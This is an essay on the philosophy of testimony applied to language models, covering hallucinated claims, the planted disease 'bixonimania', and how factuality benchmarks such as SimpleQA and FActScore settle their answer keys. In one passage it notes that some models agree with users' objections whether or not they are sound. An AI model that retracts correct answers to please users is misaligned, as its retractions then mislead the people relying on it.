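On Goldberg and Henderson's version of the view, a hearer must have no defeaters and must also watch for them, so that the hearer would have noticed any signs of trouble and withheld belief. This accounts well for the notebook case, because the reader couldn't tell a solemn alien from a facetious one and so would have missed any such signs. It also explains what is wrong with reading only a paper's abstract.

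This may let positive reasons back in. If an alert hearer notices nothing wrong, that is some evidence that the report is true. Suppose 80 of every 100 reports are true, and the hearer becomes suspicious of 60% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. That leaves 72 true reports and 8 false ones that raise no suspicion, so such a report has a 90% chance of being true, up from 80%. If the hearer were equally suspicious of true and false reports, the chance would stay at 80%.

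Anti-reductionists can answer that the hearer has this evidence but doesn't need to use it. Someone looking at a red apple would notice if the lighting were strange, but they don't infer that the apple is red from the premise that the lighting is normal. Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, thinks people always form beliefs from a speaker's word together with background memories and earlier beliefs. He takes this as a strong reason to modify or reject anti-reductionism.

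On balance, the requirement brings back something close to Fricker's monitoring, as Goldberg and Henderson themselves pointed out. To be alert to trouble, a hearer needs a skill that comes from experience with speakers of that kind, and on technical subjects also needs knowledge. But the requirement doesn't bring back the strict condition (a), because the hearer still doesn't need evidence about this particular speaker, or evidence that doesn't rest on testimony.

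Alertness also can't make up for a supply of mostly false reports. If only 10 reports in 100 are true, the same hearer accepts 9 true reports and 36 false ones, so four-fifths of the reports the hearer believes are false. Alertness helps, but default trust depends on most reports being true to begin with.

### From people to web pages

A corpus copied from the web mixes honest reports with novels, advertisements, machine-written text and planted falsehoods such as bixonimania. Reid's grounds for trust apply to some of these more than others. A novelist isn't lying but doesn't present the story as true, so neither the principle of veracity nor Burge's principle gives anyone a reason to believe it. Pretraining nevertheless treats sentences from novels and encyclopaedias alike, as words to predict.

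Reid thought that a liar tells a hundred truths for each lie because most conversation offers nothing to gain from lying. Advertisers, however, make assertions in situations where Reid would expect people to be tempted to lie. The web contains what people chose to publish, often with a motive, and one person can post the same falsehood on a thousand pages.

A language model has no natural tendency to tell the truth. Graham's earlier paper uses Alvin Goldman's term "conditionally reliable" for processes like memory, which give mostly true outputs if their inputs are mostly true. A language model is conditionally reliable at best. It can pass on the accuracy of the people whose writing it learned from, but it also adds errors, as with Adam Kalai's birthday.

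Reid's account of the listener fits pretraining even less well. He says children grow more careful after somebody deceives them, and nothing in pretraining corresponds to this. If a page contains a falsehood, training rewards the model for predicting the falsehood. The corpus may also contain a page that exposes the error, but training treats it the same as any other page. Experiments are needed to find out whether models come to favour the true version anyway.

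The modest form of Coady's argument applies to language models. A model could learn a good deal of English from novels alone, because novelists use "rain" and "umbrella" in their ordinary senses and get most everyday facts right. It would learn nothing from a corpus in which nobody used words consistently. But it would learn the words just as easily if every history book in its corpus dated a certain battle ten years too late. A model's command of the language is therefore no evidence that its training texts are right about battles or eye diseases.

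Burge's argument explicitly covers writing as well as speech. In his framework, normal conditions are those in which a competence was formed. If the framework applied to a model at all, those conditions would be its training corpus, and whether acceptance was reliable in them would depend on which texts the developer had chosen. Oddly, the model could then accept text by default only because someone else had found reasons to include it.

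What counts as a good reason for trust depends on the kind of thing one is trusting. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, compare two ways for Ben to learn the time. He can ask Mary or look at a clock. Either way, he believes that it's three o'clock without any conscious inference. They use the comparison to argue that perception plays the same part in both cases. It also shows that beliefs formed equally easily can have very different support. Trust in Mary rests on her being honest and able to tell the time. Honesty is irrelevant to the clock, which deserves trust because somebody built it to keep time and people correct it when it's wrong.

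Many documents are more like the clock. Passengers can rely on a train timetable because the company runs its trains by it and would soon hear about any mistakes. A journal article gets some support from reviewers and from the possibility of retraction, though *Cureus* took sixteen months to retract its article on dark circles. An anonymous page may have no such support, however fluent it is. A reader, or a developer choosing training text, can use these reasons for trust only if they can tell which kind of document they have.

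The case for default trust is strongest where a model's input most resembles ordinary conversation, as when users talk about their own lives. They know the facts and rarely have a motive to lie, and a chatbot that demanded proof of personal details, such as a sister's name, would be useless. It can also take a user's word that her eyelids itch. If she adds that she has bixonimania, her statement is good evidence of what she has read or heard, but it does little to show that the disease exists.

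## Views that look at the speaker and the chain of reports

This user may have read about bixonimania on a page that looked like any other medical page and had no reason to doubt it, but somebody had already made the disease up. Reductionists and anti-reductionists mostly ask what a listener needs for warrant. Some philosophers think warrant also depends on the speaker and on whoever the speaker got the claim from.

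Goldberg supports this with a pair of cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In both, Wilma knows that Fred is reliable, and he tells her that Barney has been at a stonecutters' conference all day. In one case, Fred knows this. In the other, he makes it up for reasons of his own, which he has never done before, and by luck Barney was there. Wilma has the same evidence and takes the same care in both cases, yet she seems to know where Barney was only when Fred knows. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Adam Kalai's birthday correctly, a user who believed the answer would have been no better off than Wilma is when Fred makes up his story.

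### A view that asks something of both

Lackey's hybrid view sets one condition for the listener and one for the speaker. The listener needs some reasons to trust the speaker that don't come from testimony, but these only have to be strong enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. The speaker has to be reliable in fact, whether or not the listener can show it. Because the view also requires a reliable speaker, the listener's reasons can be much weaker than reductionists usually demand, so small children should be able to have them. The view still excludes the alien notebook, since its reader has no reason to rely on it.

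A case from David Barnett poses a problem for views on which a speaker's reliability helps justify the listener's belief. Rebecca tells a driver that traffic is bad on one motorway, and Umar tells the driver that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but the driver has no way of knowing this. It seems arbitrary to hold that the driver is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar.

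One solution is to separate justification from knowledge, as the philosopher Robert Audi does. On this view, the driver's justification depends only on the driver, who is equally justified in believing both reports. Knowledge also depends on the speaker, so the driver can gain it only from Rebecca.

The same distinction is useful for language models. Suppose a model properly summarises two medical papers about a disease, but one of the papers turns out to contain fabricated data. A reader can learn about the disease only from the summary of the other paper. Training can improve how a model handles a document, but not whether the document is true.

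### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

If Gretchen knows that the bakery is closed and tells a neighbour, the neighbour can come to know it too. Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour can still come to know it if Gretchen doesn't know, but says the bakery is closed anyway and happens to be right. On the transmission view, held by Burge and many others, testimony only passes knowledge on, so nobody can learn from a speaker something that the speaker doesn't know. Its defenders compare testimony with memory, since a person can't know something by remembering it if they never knew it before.

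Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them. She still tells her class of nine- and ten-year-olds that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Stella doesn't know this, because knowing something requires believing it. Her pupils apparently do know it, and if so, testimony has given them knowledge that their teacher lacked.

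This matters for language models because it is doubtful that they believe anything. If they don't, and people can learn a claim only from a speaker who believes it, then nobody can learn anything by trusting a model, however accurate it is. But Stella's pupils can learn from her because what she says in class reliably follows the textbooks, and the textbooks are right. This suggests that a speaker doesn't have to believe a claim for others to learn it from them.

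Stella doesn't believe this claim, but she has many other beliefs, including beliefs about what the textbooks say and what her job requires, so the example doesn't show that a speaker could do without beliefs altogether. The example also depends on the fact that Stella would have taught a different ancestor if the textbooks had named one. A model's answer about the capital of Australia probably depends on its training text in the same way, since the model would very likely have learned a different name if the text had given one. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for one birthday evidently didn't depend on any record of the right one. The comparison with Stella can therefore hold for some of a model's answers but not others.

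Lackey also argues that a listener can fail to gain knowledge from a speaker who has it. In her example, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but Quinn would have believed it just as firmly with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was joking. Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving. A model that repeated whatever the top search result contained would have the same fault, even when the result was correct.

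### Someone who found out

In her later work, Elizabeth Fricker holds that if a person knows something only because they trusted a speaker, the speaker must know it too. If the speaker also learned it by trusting somebody, that person must know it as well. This can't continue forever, so she concludes that someone in the chain must know it first-hand. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article likewise holds that the chain must end in a speaker who knows directly, for example by perception.

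Stella's case is a problem for the claim that every speaker in the chain must know, but not for the conclusion that somebody must, because her textbooks rely on biologists who studied the fossils. The chain behind Copilot's answer about bixonimania included no such people, since nobody had ever diagnosed a case.

Another of Lackey's examples is harder for Fricker to explain. An eye doctor tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is normally right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and later mentions it to a friend. She has a good reason to distrust her eyes, so arguably she doesn't know there was a badger. Her friend has never heard about the drops and does seem to learn from her that there was one. If so, even the first person in a chain of reports doesn't have to know what she reports,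 although Persia was still in a position to see the badger.

Sometimes different people each know only part of a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a 47-member United Nations commission on population. Suppose the commission reports that the population has risen in North America, stayed level in Central America and fallen in South America. Different members worked on different regions and didn't compare notes, so nobody knew the whole claim before the report came out. It would be strange to say that readers can't learn it from the report. This case fits a more modest version of Fricker's requirement, under which each part of a claim has to go back to someone who was able to find it out.

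Models often combine reports in a similar way. A model might work out from a train timetable and a museum's opening hours that a visitor will arrive before closing time, though nobody has written this down. Its answer meets the modest requirement because the railway and the museum each know their part. But a combined answer can be false even when each part came from someone who knew it. For example, a model could take a correct prevalence figure from one paper and attach it to a disease described in another.

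### "How do you know?"

People seldom trace a chain of reports unless they doubt one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who warns a friend not to touch a plant because it is Pacific poison oak. When asked how they know, the speaker says that Suneet told them, and that he lives nearby and knows a little about plants. In another version, the source is Margae, who has a doctorate in plant biology and studies this species. The second answer is better, but the friend can learn from either one whom to ask next.

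*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026), drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, explains that an assertion normally commits a speaker to give reasons when challenged and to update if shown to be wrong. A speaker who has learned something from someone else may have no reasons beyond that person's word. They can still meet the commitment by naming the source, who then has to answer the challenge or pass it further back. Goldberg and other philosophers call this passing the buck.

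Tracing a challenge back to the original speakers can reveal problems that aren't apparent from the claim alone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two detectives separately report that exactly one person stole the curry from a restaurant. Dell thinks it was only Steph, and Doris thinks it was only Seth. Anyone who heard just their shared conclusion would think it was well supported, but would find that their evidence conflicts after asking each of them how they knew.

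When a model makes a claim from a visible source, it can pass a challenge back to that source. If it names the preprint by Izgubljenovic and Tippet, a user can open the paper and find the professor at Starfleet Academy. The model usually can't do this for a claim from memory, because pretraining ordinarily doesn't store which page a claim came from. When a user asks for a source, the model may well produce one, but that reference is also a claim from memory and could be as wrong as the three titles for Kalai's dissertation. Whether developers can train models to keep track of their sources is a technical question.

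People forget their sources too. Hardly anyone could say who first told them that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but nobody thinks they should stop saying it, because a doubter can check any atlas. This doesn't work for the prevalence of a rare eye condition, which may come from a single paper. A model's inability to name its source therefore matters most for obscure claims, where users are also least likely to notice an error.

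### What an expert may say flatly

Some philosophers think naming the source on request isn't always enough. A common view is that anyone who knows something is entitled to assert it, as far as evidence goes, even if saying it would be rude or unwise. Lackey disputes this in *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge*. In her main example, Matilda, a cancer specialist, has ordered scans for a patient, Derek. The results arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek, truthfully, that he has pancreatic cancer.

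In Lackey's view, Matilda knows the diagnosis but shouldn't have stated it flatly. Her knowledge is second-hand, because it comes only from Nancy's word, and isolated, because she knows almost nothing else about the case. Derek can reasonably expect his specialist to explain the diagnosis at least in part, and Matilda can't. If Nancy had gone through the results with her, Matilda would have had what Lackey calls second-hand expertise and could properly have stated the diagnosis flatly.

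Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, argue that Matilda lacks an understanding of why Derek got this diagnosis, including how the scans support it and what they rule out. Understanding cancer in general isn't enough. Even if she were the world's leading authority on the disease, Derek would be annoyed to learn that she hadn't seen his results. She doesn't need to understand why he became ill, which might involve his family history or an old infection. Carter and Gordon apply this standard only to some assertions. They think a maths teacher should be able to tell a pupil more than that "the answer key says so", but that someone can say a bird is yellow without being able to explain why it is.

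Several critics don't accept the example. It requires that Matilda knows the diagnosis but may not assert it, and Anderson, in *Knowledge and Assertion*, rejects that combination. Peter Milne has suggested that she fails in her social role as a doctor and that her evidence isn't at fault. Carter and Gordon, following Lackey, reply that hospitals expect specialists to understand their diagnoses because a diagnosis without that understanding is worse supported.

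In *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, Benton changes the case so that Nancy, now a fully qualified colleague, sits in on the appointment, ready to answer questions. Matilda says the same words on the same evidence, and there no longer seems to be anything wrong with her saying them. If so, the problem wasn't Matilda's own evidence for the diagnosis. At most, Derek was entitled to have someone there who could explain it. Benton doubts that even this is a rule about evidence. Matilda could say that she hasn't yet reviewed the results properly and offer another appointment to discuss them. Lackey thinks Derek would be right to resent the flat diagnosis even if Matilda admitted she hadn't seen the scans, whereas Benton thinks any remaining resentment would be about compassion or professional conduct.

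The most damaging objection to Lackey's rule is that, if it were correct, a great deal of good science and medicine would consist of improper assertions. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, point to Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, who reported figures on deaths, variants and vaccines in televised briefings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The figures came almost entirely from other people's analyses. Whitty was speaking as an expert, and nobody criticised him for not having done the analyses himself. Bird and Hills also describe a haematologist whose laboratory sends her only the result when a blood test is straightforward, and the full data when it isn't. Checking the straightforward cases would waste her time, because she would reach the same result.

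Bird and Hills also imagine an awkward conversation between Matilda and Derek. Lackey's rule seems to let Matilda tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, and that whatever Nancy knows is true. But when he asks whether he has cancer, she has to reply that she isn't in a position to tell him. Bird and Hills suspect that people's judgements about the original case depend on what they are used to as patients. Someone who pays a specialist's fees expects the specialist's own opinion, while Bird and Hills, who use a national health service, are content if the system as a whole is reliable.

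Bird and Hills seem right that second-hand knowledge is often enough for a flat assertion, even from an expert. But everyone in this dispute assumes that the source is reliable and the claim is true. Copilot's description of bixonimania met neither condition, so none of these philosophers would have to defend it. They would disagree about, for example, a model that correctly repeats one line from a sound medical guideline without access to the rest. Lackey's rule would count against stating the line flatly if users expected an expert's explanation, while Bird and Hills would see nothing wrong with it.

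Even if Carter and Gordon ask too much of speakers, looking for the grounds of a claim is a good way to catch errors. A model that had tried to explain why anyone believed in bixonimania would have had to look at the trial, where it would have found the "fifty made-up individuals". If a model has the full text of a sound paper, it can describe how the researchers reached their result, so its claim is no longer isolated.

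Lackey's own examples also suggest that grounds matter more than belief. Benton points to another of her doctors, Sebastian, a paediatrician who has studied vaccines for years. After his daughter's autism diagnosis he is so distressed that he stops believing vaccines are safe, though he recognises that the evidence hasn't changed. When a patient's parents ask, he tells them that vaccines don't cause autism, and Lackey thinks he is right to do so. Sebastian has the evidence, so he may assert something he doesn't believe, while Matilda may not assert something she knows. Benton finds this combination uncomfortable. For a model, it would mean that lacking beliefs was less of an obstacle to asserting something than lacking reasons to give.

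### Whether a model asserts anything

Sebastian and Matilda are people, but a rule about what speakers may assert applies to a model only if the model can assert something. Bell (2026) reports in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most philosophers think a speaker testifies only if they intend to communicate. Current models probably have no intentions, so by that definition they don't testify.

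Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for a system to be able to assert. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those who interact with it must be able to sanction it. They include sanctions because they regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms. For example, people may sanction a neighbour who keeps giving wrong directions by no longer asking for them. Butlin and Viebahn think that models with only pretraining don't meet the first condition. Models fine-tuned for correctness or groundedness may meet it, but still can't be sanctioned.

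A user who receives a wrong answer can't hold the model to account in the conversation. Training penalises false answers, which might seem to be a sanction, but developers impose these penalties, mostly before release. Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which a system produces on behalf of people. If a shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, it is natural to say that the shop has misinformed its customers. It is less clear that a developer asserts everything its general-purpose model outputs about medieval Hungary, when nobody at the company has seen the answer.

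Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies for a different reason that present models can assert. When people share knowledge in the ideal way, they cooperate, and cooperation requires what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act on it. In a joint activity, a partner who shows this respect is owed it in return. Someone who benefits from a partner's effort to get things right, and makes no such effort for them, is freeloading. But people don't owe language models this respect, so models can't have it themselves. They therefore can't be cooperative speakers or do what a person does in asserting something.

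The argument also aims to rule out substitutes for assertion. A defender of models could concede that models don't have intentions but say they make "quasi-assertions", which inform people in the same way. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller asked why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer plays the same words over the same loudspeaker. Passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't make quasi-assertions either, and if it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge.

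The argument is weakest where it moves from what people owe models to what models are like. Someone could accept that nobody owes a chatbot respect, yet think that it is disposed to fit its answers to what a user wants to know, and that this disposition creates an obligation only when a person has it. Almotahari would reply that a disposition that creates no obligation isn't respect. But then much depends on a definition, and Almotahari accepts that "assertion" here is partly a choice of terminology. Almotahari also leaves open that models might transmit knowledge as reliable clocks do, which would be enough for a passenger who wants to know when a flight leaves.

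Freiman has since proposed a new category, "AI-testimony", for answers that resemble testimony but come from a machine. Such answers don't fit the usual idea of testimony, which assumes a human speaker. They also differ from instrument readings, because people take in what the words mean. Rico Hauswald has similarly revised the concept of an epistemic authority so that it can include AI systems. Bell doubts that changing the concepts helps much, because people still need a way to decide when to believe a chatbot's answers.

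Bell proposes instead to treat models as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. The method comes from Mary Hesse's account of how scientists use analogies. Physicists have modelled gas molecules as billiard balls, which also move and collide but, unlike molecules, have colours. The comparison is useful as long as the conclusion depends only on shared properties. Bell lists how models are and aren't like human testifiers, then checks which of those properties an argument needs.

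This is a sensible way to use the older debate, and it shows which parts of that debate apply to models. Arguments about reliability apply, because a model can have a track record on a subject. Adler's point that strangers usually find lying more trouble than telling the truth doesn't apply, and neither does Hume's remark about the shame of being caught in a lie, because both depend on human motives.

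Many users already treat models as testifiers. Petruzella observes that they argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated when they are evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. He concludes that this commits them to treating models consistently as speakers. These habits are good evidence of what users expect from a model, but not that the model can meet those expectations. When a person says "You're right, I was mistaken", this is normally informative because they would have rejected a bad objection. Some models tend to agree with users whether or not the objection is good, so their retractions are little evidence that the original claim was wrong.

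### Hallucination on either view

The dispute does affect which criticisms make sense, because only something that can assert can lie or break its word. If models can't assert, nobody lied when DeepSeek-V3 produced a false birthday, and a user who wants to complain has to complain to the company. The dispute also affects whether to trust models by default. Reid's and Burge's arguments for default trust are about speakers, so someone who denies that models are speakers will want evidence that a model is reliable before trusting it, as with any new instrument.

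But the birthday was a plausible falsehood, and so a hallucination, whether it was an assertion, a quasi-assertion or a reading from a machine. Developers can therefore try to reduce false answers without first settling whether models testify.

They also don't have to settle it to see what was wrong with guessing, since a clock's reading and a speaker's word both have to depend on the facts. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google take this approach in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They define an epistemic AI agent by what it does, leave open whether it has justified beliefs, and note that on some theories its outputs can be justified as long as they reliably track the truth. A correct guess at Kalai's birthday would have matched an answer key, but nobody could have learned the date from it, just as nobody can learn the time from a stopped clock that happens to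 be right.

Chains matter for instruments as well. Someone can set a kitchen clock by a watch, and the watch by the station clock, but somebody must have set one of them by something that keeps accurate time. Copilot's answer about bixonimania went back to people who had made the disease up, so a user couldn't have learned anything about eye disease from it, whether Copilot was testifying or working only as an instrument. If the answer had named the preprint, the user could at least have found out that the disease was invented.

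## Which errors count as hallucinations, and who settles what is true

Copilot's answer about bixonimania was false, but whether it was a hallucination depends on the standard. Engineers have proposed two standards, falsehood and lack of grounding. The philosophers' views suggest three more. On all three, an output is a hallucination if it lacks warrant, but reductionists, anti-reductionists and those who look at the whole chain of reports understand warrant differently. None of these philosophers proposed such a definition, but in most cases their views imply whether an output is a hallucination.

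Six cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a model guesses a birthday and gets it wrong. In the second, it guesses one and happens to get it right. In the third, it describes bixonimania as real. In the fourth, it takes an actor's correct date of birth from a fan site that makes up half its dates. In the fifth, it says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which it learned from thousands of good pages, none of which it can name. In the sixth, a model trained only on texts from 1950 says that human cells have 48 chromosomes, the number textbooks gave for decades until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published a count of 46 in 1956.

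In the table, "yes" means the output is a hallucination by that standard. "Split" means people who hold the same view would disagree with each other.

| Case | Falsehood | Lack of grounding | Lack of warrant: reductionist | Lack of warrant: anti-reductionist | Lack of warrant: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guessed birthday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right guessed birthday | No | Split | Yes | Yes | Yes |
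| Bixonimania described as real | Yes | Split | Yes | Split | Yes |
| True claim from an unreliable site | No | No | Yes | Split | Split |
| True claim from many good texts, source lost | No | No | Split | No | Split |
| False claim that every good source made | Yes | No | Split | No | Split |

Only the wrong birthday gets the same verdict from everyone.

### Lucky guesses

All three groups of philosophers would object to a right guess, even though it meets that standard because it isn't a falsehood. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Even Crispin Sartwell's definition, which requires only true belief, excludes a lucky guess, because Sartwell doesn't count a guess as a belief. Anti-reductionists let a hearer believe what someone has said by default, but that doesn't justify the model's guess, because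 nobody had told the model this date.

*Chinese Chat Room* (Šekrst, 2024) applies reliabilism to models. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process behind it produces mostly true beliefs. Šekrst argues that models with safeguards such as web search can count as generally reliable. But a generally reliable model may still guess birthdays, and a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries. A reliabilist therefore has to judge the guessing separately from everything else the model does.

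Whether a correct guess meets the grounding standard depends on how the standard is defined, because some page in the training data may well contain the right date. The guess is grounded if the standard only requires that some text support it, but not if the model must have got the date from that text. Most people who ask about grounding probably want to know whether the model used the page, but this is much harder to test than whether such a page exists.

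### Repeated errors

It is also unclear whether an answer that repeats the bixonimania claim is grounded, since the preprint withdraws that claim. The whole preprint shouldn't count as support for it. But a search tool may pass a model only part of a page, and a checker given only the abstract would rate the answer as grounded.

Anti-reductionists would disagree among themselves about what the model should have noticed. On a lenient view, a model that received only the abstract had no defeater, so it had warrant. On a stricter view, it should have looked further. The stricter view seems better for a model, which has more background information than most readers. Its training data contains plenty of optics, so it could have noticed that the preprint's "blue" light was mostly not blue. Reductionists don't have to settle this, because the model had no reason to trust the authors, and neither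 do people who look at the chain of testimony, because nobody in it had ever seen a case.

The chromosome count was just as false, but a careful reader in 1950 could not have avoided the error. Anti-reductionists would find no defeater. A local reductionist such as Fricker would find good reasons to trust biologists about cells, while a strict reductionist would still object that a text-only model has no reasons independent of testimony. Philosophers who judge a claim by the chain of testimony behind it would also disagree with each other. This chain went back to scientists who had looked through microscopes and miscounted, so nobody in it knew the number. The claim therefore had no warrant if warrant requires that someone knew, but it had plenty if justification from normally reliable speakers is enough.

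### Truths with weak support

A reductionist would say the model had no good reason to accept the fan site's date for the actor's birthday. An anti-reductionist would say it could accept the date by default, unless its training data included evidence that the site was unreliable. Complaints about made-up dates, for example, would be an undercutting defeater.

The chain view gives two answers here. On the transmission view, the answer depends on whether the site's author knew this particular date, perhaps from an interview with the actor. On Lackey's view, the speaker has to be reliable, and a site that makes up half its dates isn't.

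Reductionists disagree about the Canberra example for the same reason they disagree about the chromosome example. The strict version of reductionism would count nearly every factual statement by a text-only model as a hallucination, which would make the word useless to developers. Philosophers who hold the chain view also disagree. Fricker requires only that the chain go back to someone who knew, and here it does. Philosophers who expect speakers to refer challenges to their source would find a minor fault, because the model can't name one.

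### One word for several faults

If all of these faults counted as hallucinations, the total would be hard to interpret. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 10% of their answers. One guesses birthdays, and the other repeats whatever it finds on planted web pages. Training the first model to say "I don't know" would help it a great deal. The second model found an answer and had a source for it, so it needs to get better at judging sources.

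The word "hallucination" also fits some of these faults badly. Šekrst notes that computer vision researchers first used it for adding detail to an image, and that in psychology it means perceiving something without any external stimulus. Both uses suggest making something up, but Copilot had a stimulus, whatever page it found. Engineers still use the word inconsistently. Šekrst cites a definition under which a true response can be a hallucination if the text provided doesn't confirm it. By contrast, the hallucination benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) separates its test from tests of factuality, which deal with "the absolute fact".

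Separate labels such as "fabrication", "repeated error" and "unwarranted truth" would be more informative. They would distinguish the wrong birthday from bixonimania and cover the right birthday, which the falsehood standard ignores. But "repeated error" covers both bixonimania and the chromosome count, though only bixonimania was avoidable. A right guess also fits two labels, because "fabrication" describes where a claim came from and "unwarranted truth" describes its truth and support. It would be cleaner to record separately whether the claim is true, whether a source supplied it, and whether there was good reason to trust that source.

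Recording where a claim came from is difficult if the model made it from memory. Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, studied answers about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, whose income limits vary by state. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly gave Oklahoma's limit for parents in July 2025 as 41%. That was Iowa's limit at the time. It had also been Oklahoma's limit in 2018, and again in 2022 under a different way of counting income. The model may have confused two states, repeated an old figure or made up a number that happened to match. Feng proves that if two sources give the same value, no method that uses only the question, the answer and the documents can identify which source the model used.

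The number of apparent fabrications also depends on how many documents one searches. Claude gave 62 wrong answers that it repeated each time Feng asked the question. When Feng compared them only with other states' current limits, 25 matched nothing. That number fell to 6 after Feng added earlier years and the other figures in each state's own records. Some of the new matches are probably coincidences, since a made-up percentage can easily match one in a large table.

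Labels of origin are therefore most useful when a model answers from visible sources, because developers can record what it read. When a model answers from memory, it is usually easier to find out whether the answer is false than where it came from. This is a good practical reason to keep "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods and add the other labels when there is evidence for them.

Falsehood is also the only standard in the table without a split verdict, because the description of each case already includes whether the claim is true. When developers grade a real answer, somebody has to find this out, usually by reading what other people wrote.

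### Where the answers in the key come from

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest, but later benchmarks adopted much of its method. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how they settled the answers. A human annotator wrote a question with a single answer that shouldn't change over time, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. The annotator could keep the question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. A second annotator then answered it without seeing the original answer. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed, if the second annotator thought the answer was disputable or likely to change, or if all the supporting pages came from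 one website.

Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions to estimate how many errors were left in the benchmark. ChatGPT graded the answers and marked 56 wrong. Wei and colleagues then read all 56. ChatGPT had misgraded 15, and in 13 the annotator had given an incomplete answer or contradicted their own source. The other 28 revealed problems with the benchmark, so Wei and colleagues put its error rate at about 3%. Some questions had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. On other questions, good sources disagreed. Wikipedia and history.com, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

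This method can find only the errors that make annotators disagree. If all three read the same mistaken page, they will agree on a wrong answer. That could easily happen, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Requiring two websites as sources helps only if neither copied the other.

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reviewed the questions again and kept 1,000 of them, as they describe in *SimpleQA Verified*. They first removed questions that shared a source page or closely resembled each other. The original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They also removed questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI developers' use of their sites. After they balanced the topics and answer types, 1,218 questions remained.

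They then compared the original source pages with the answers of several models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had sources that supported different answers, and 44 numerical questions whose sources didn't match the answer key to within 5%. They also corrected some answers and links. Finally, they dropped 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly.

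The 145 questions with ambiguous wording or conflicting sources made up 12% of the 1,218, about four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Haas and colleagues had already favoured difficult questions, and a question can be ambiguous even when the answer key is right. Even so, Haas and colleagues looked more closely and found much more to doubt than the third annotator had.

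Haas and colleagues also replaced many exact figures with ranges. The old key gave the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 as 8,282, and the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This is sensible when sources round their figures or count differently, but it also means a model can be marked correct when it invents a precise figure. One model gave "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as 2,111,532. The key's figure is 2,111,578, but the model's answer now counts as correct.

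### Checking long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and nobody has written a key for it in advance. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a way to check such answers that much later work has built on. They asked models for biographies of 183 people and split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. Annotators then looked for support for each relevant fact in English Wikipedia. If a response *y* contains *n* atomic facts, including any irrelevant ones, and the source *C* supports *s* of them, its score is

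f(y) = s / n

A model's FActScore is the average of these scores, leaving out responses in which it declined to answer.

Min and colleagues deliberately measure whether a chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. They assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, makes the same assumptions. By this method, a model that said humans have 48 chromosomes, rather than 46, would have received a perfect score against an encyclopaedia from 1950.

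Biographies meet the assumptions reasonably well. When two annotators labelled the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the model. But Wikipedia doesn't contain everything and isn't always right. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity. Seven failed mainly because Wikipedia didn't mention something it probably would have mentioned if true, such as an actor's donations to charity. Another claim, that a film won its director several awards for a debut, repeated an error in Wikipedia's text, although a table there correctly listed only one award.

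Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker, which finds relevant passages in Wikipedia and has a language model judge whether each claim is true. The error rate they report, below 2%, is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a model as a whole. If 60 of 100 claims had support, and the checker wrongly rejected ten of these and wrongly accepted ten of the rest, its total would still be 60, but 20 of its verdicts would be wrong. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their checker is imperfect on individual claims, which is a serious limitation if developers want to reward or correct a model claim by claim.

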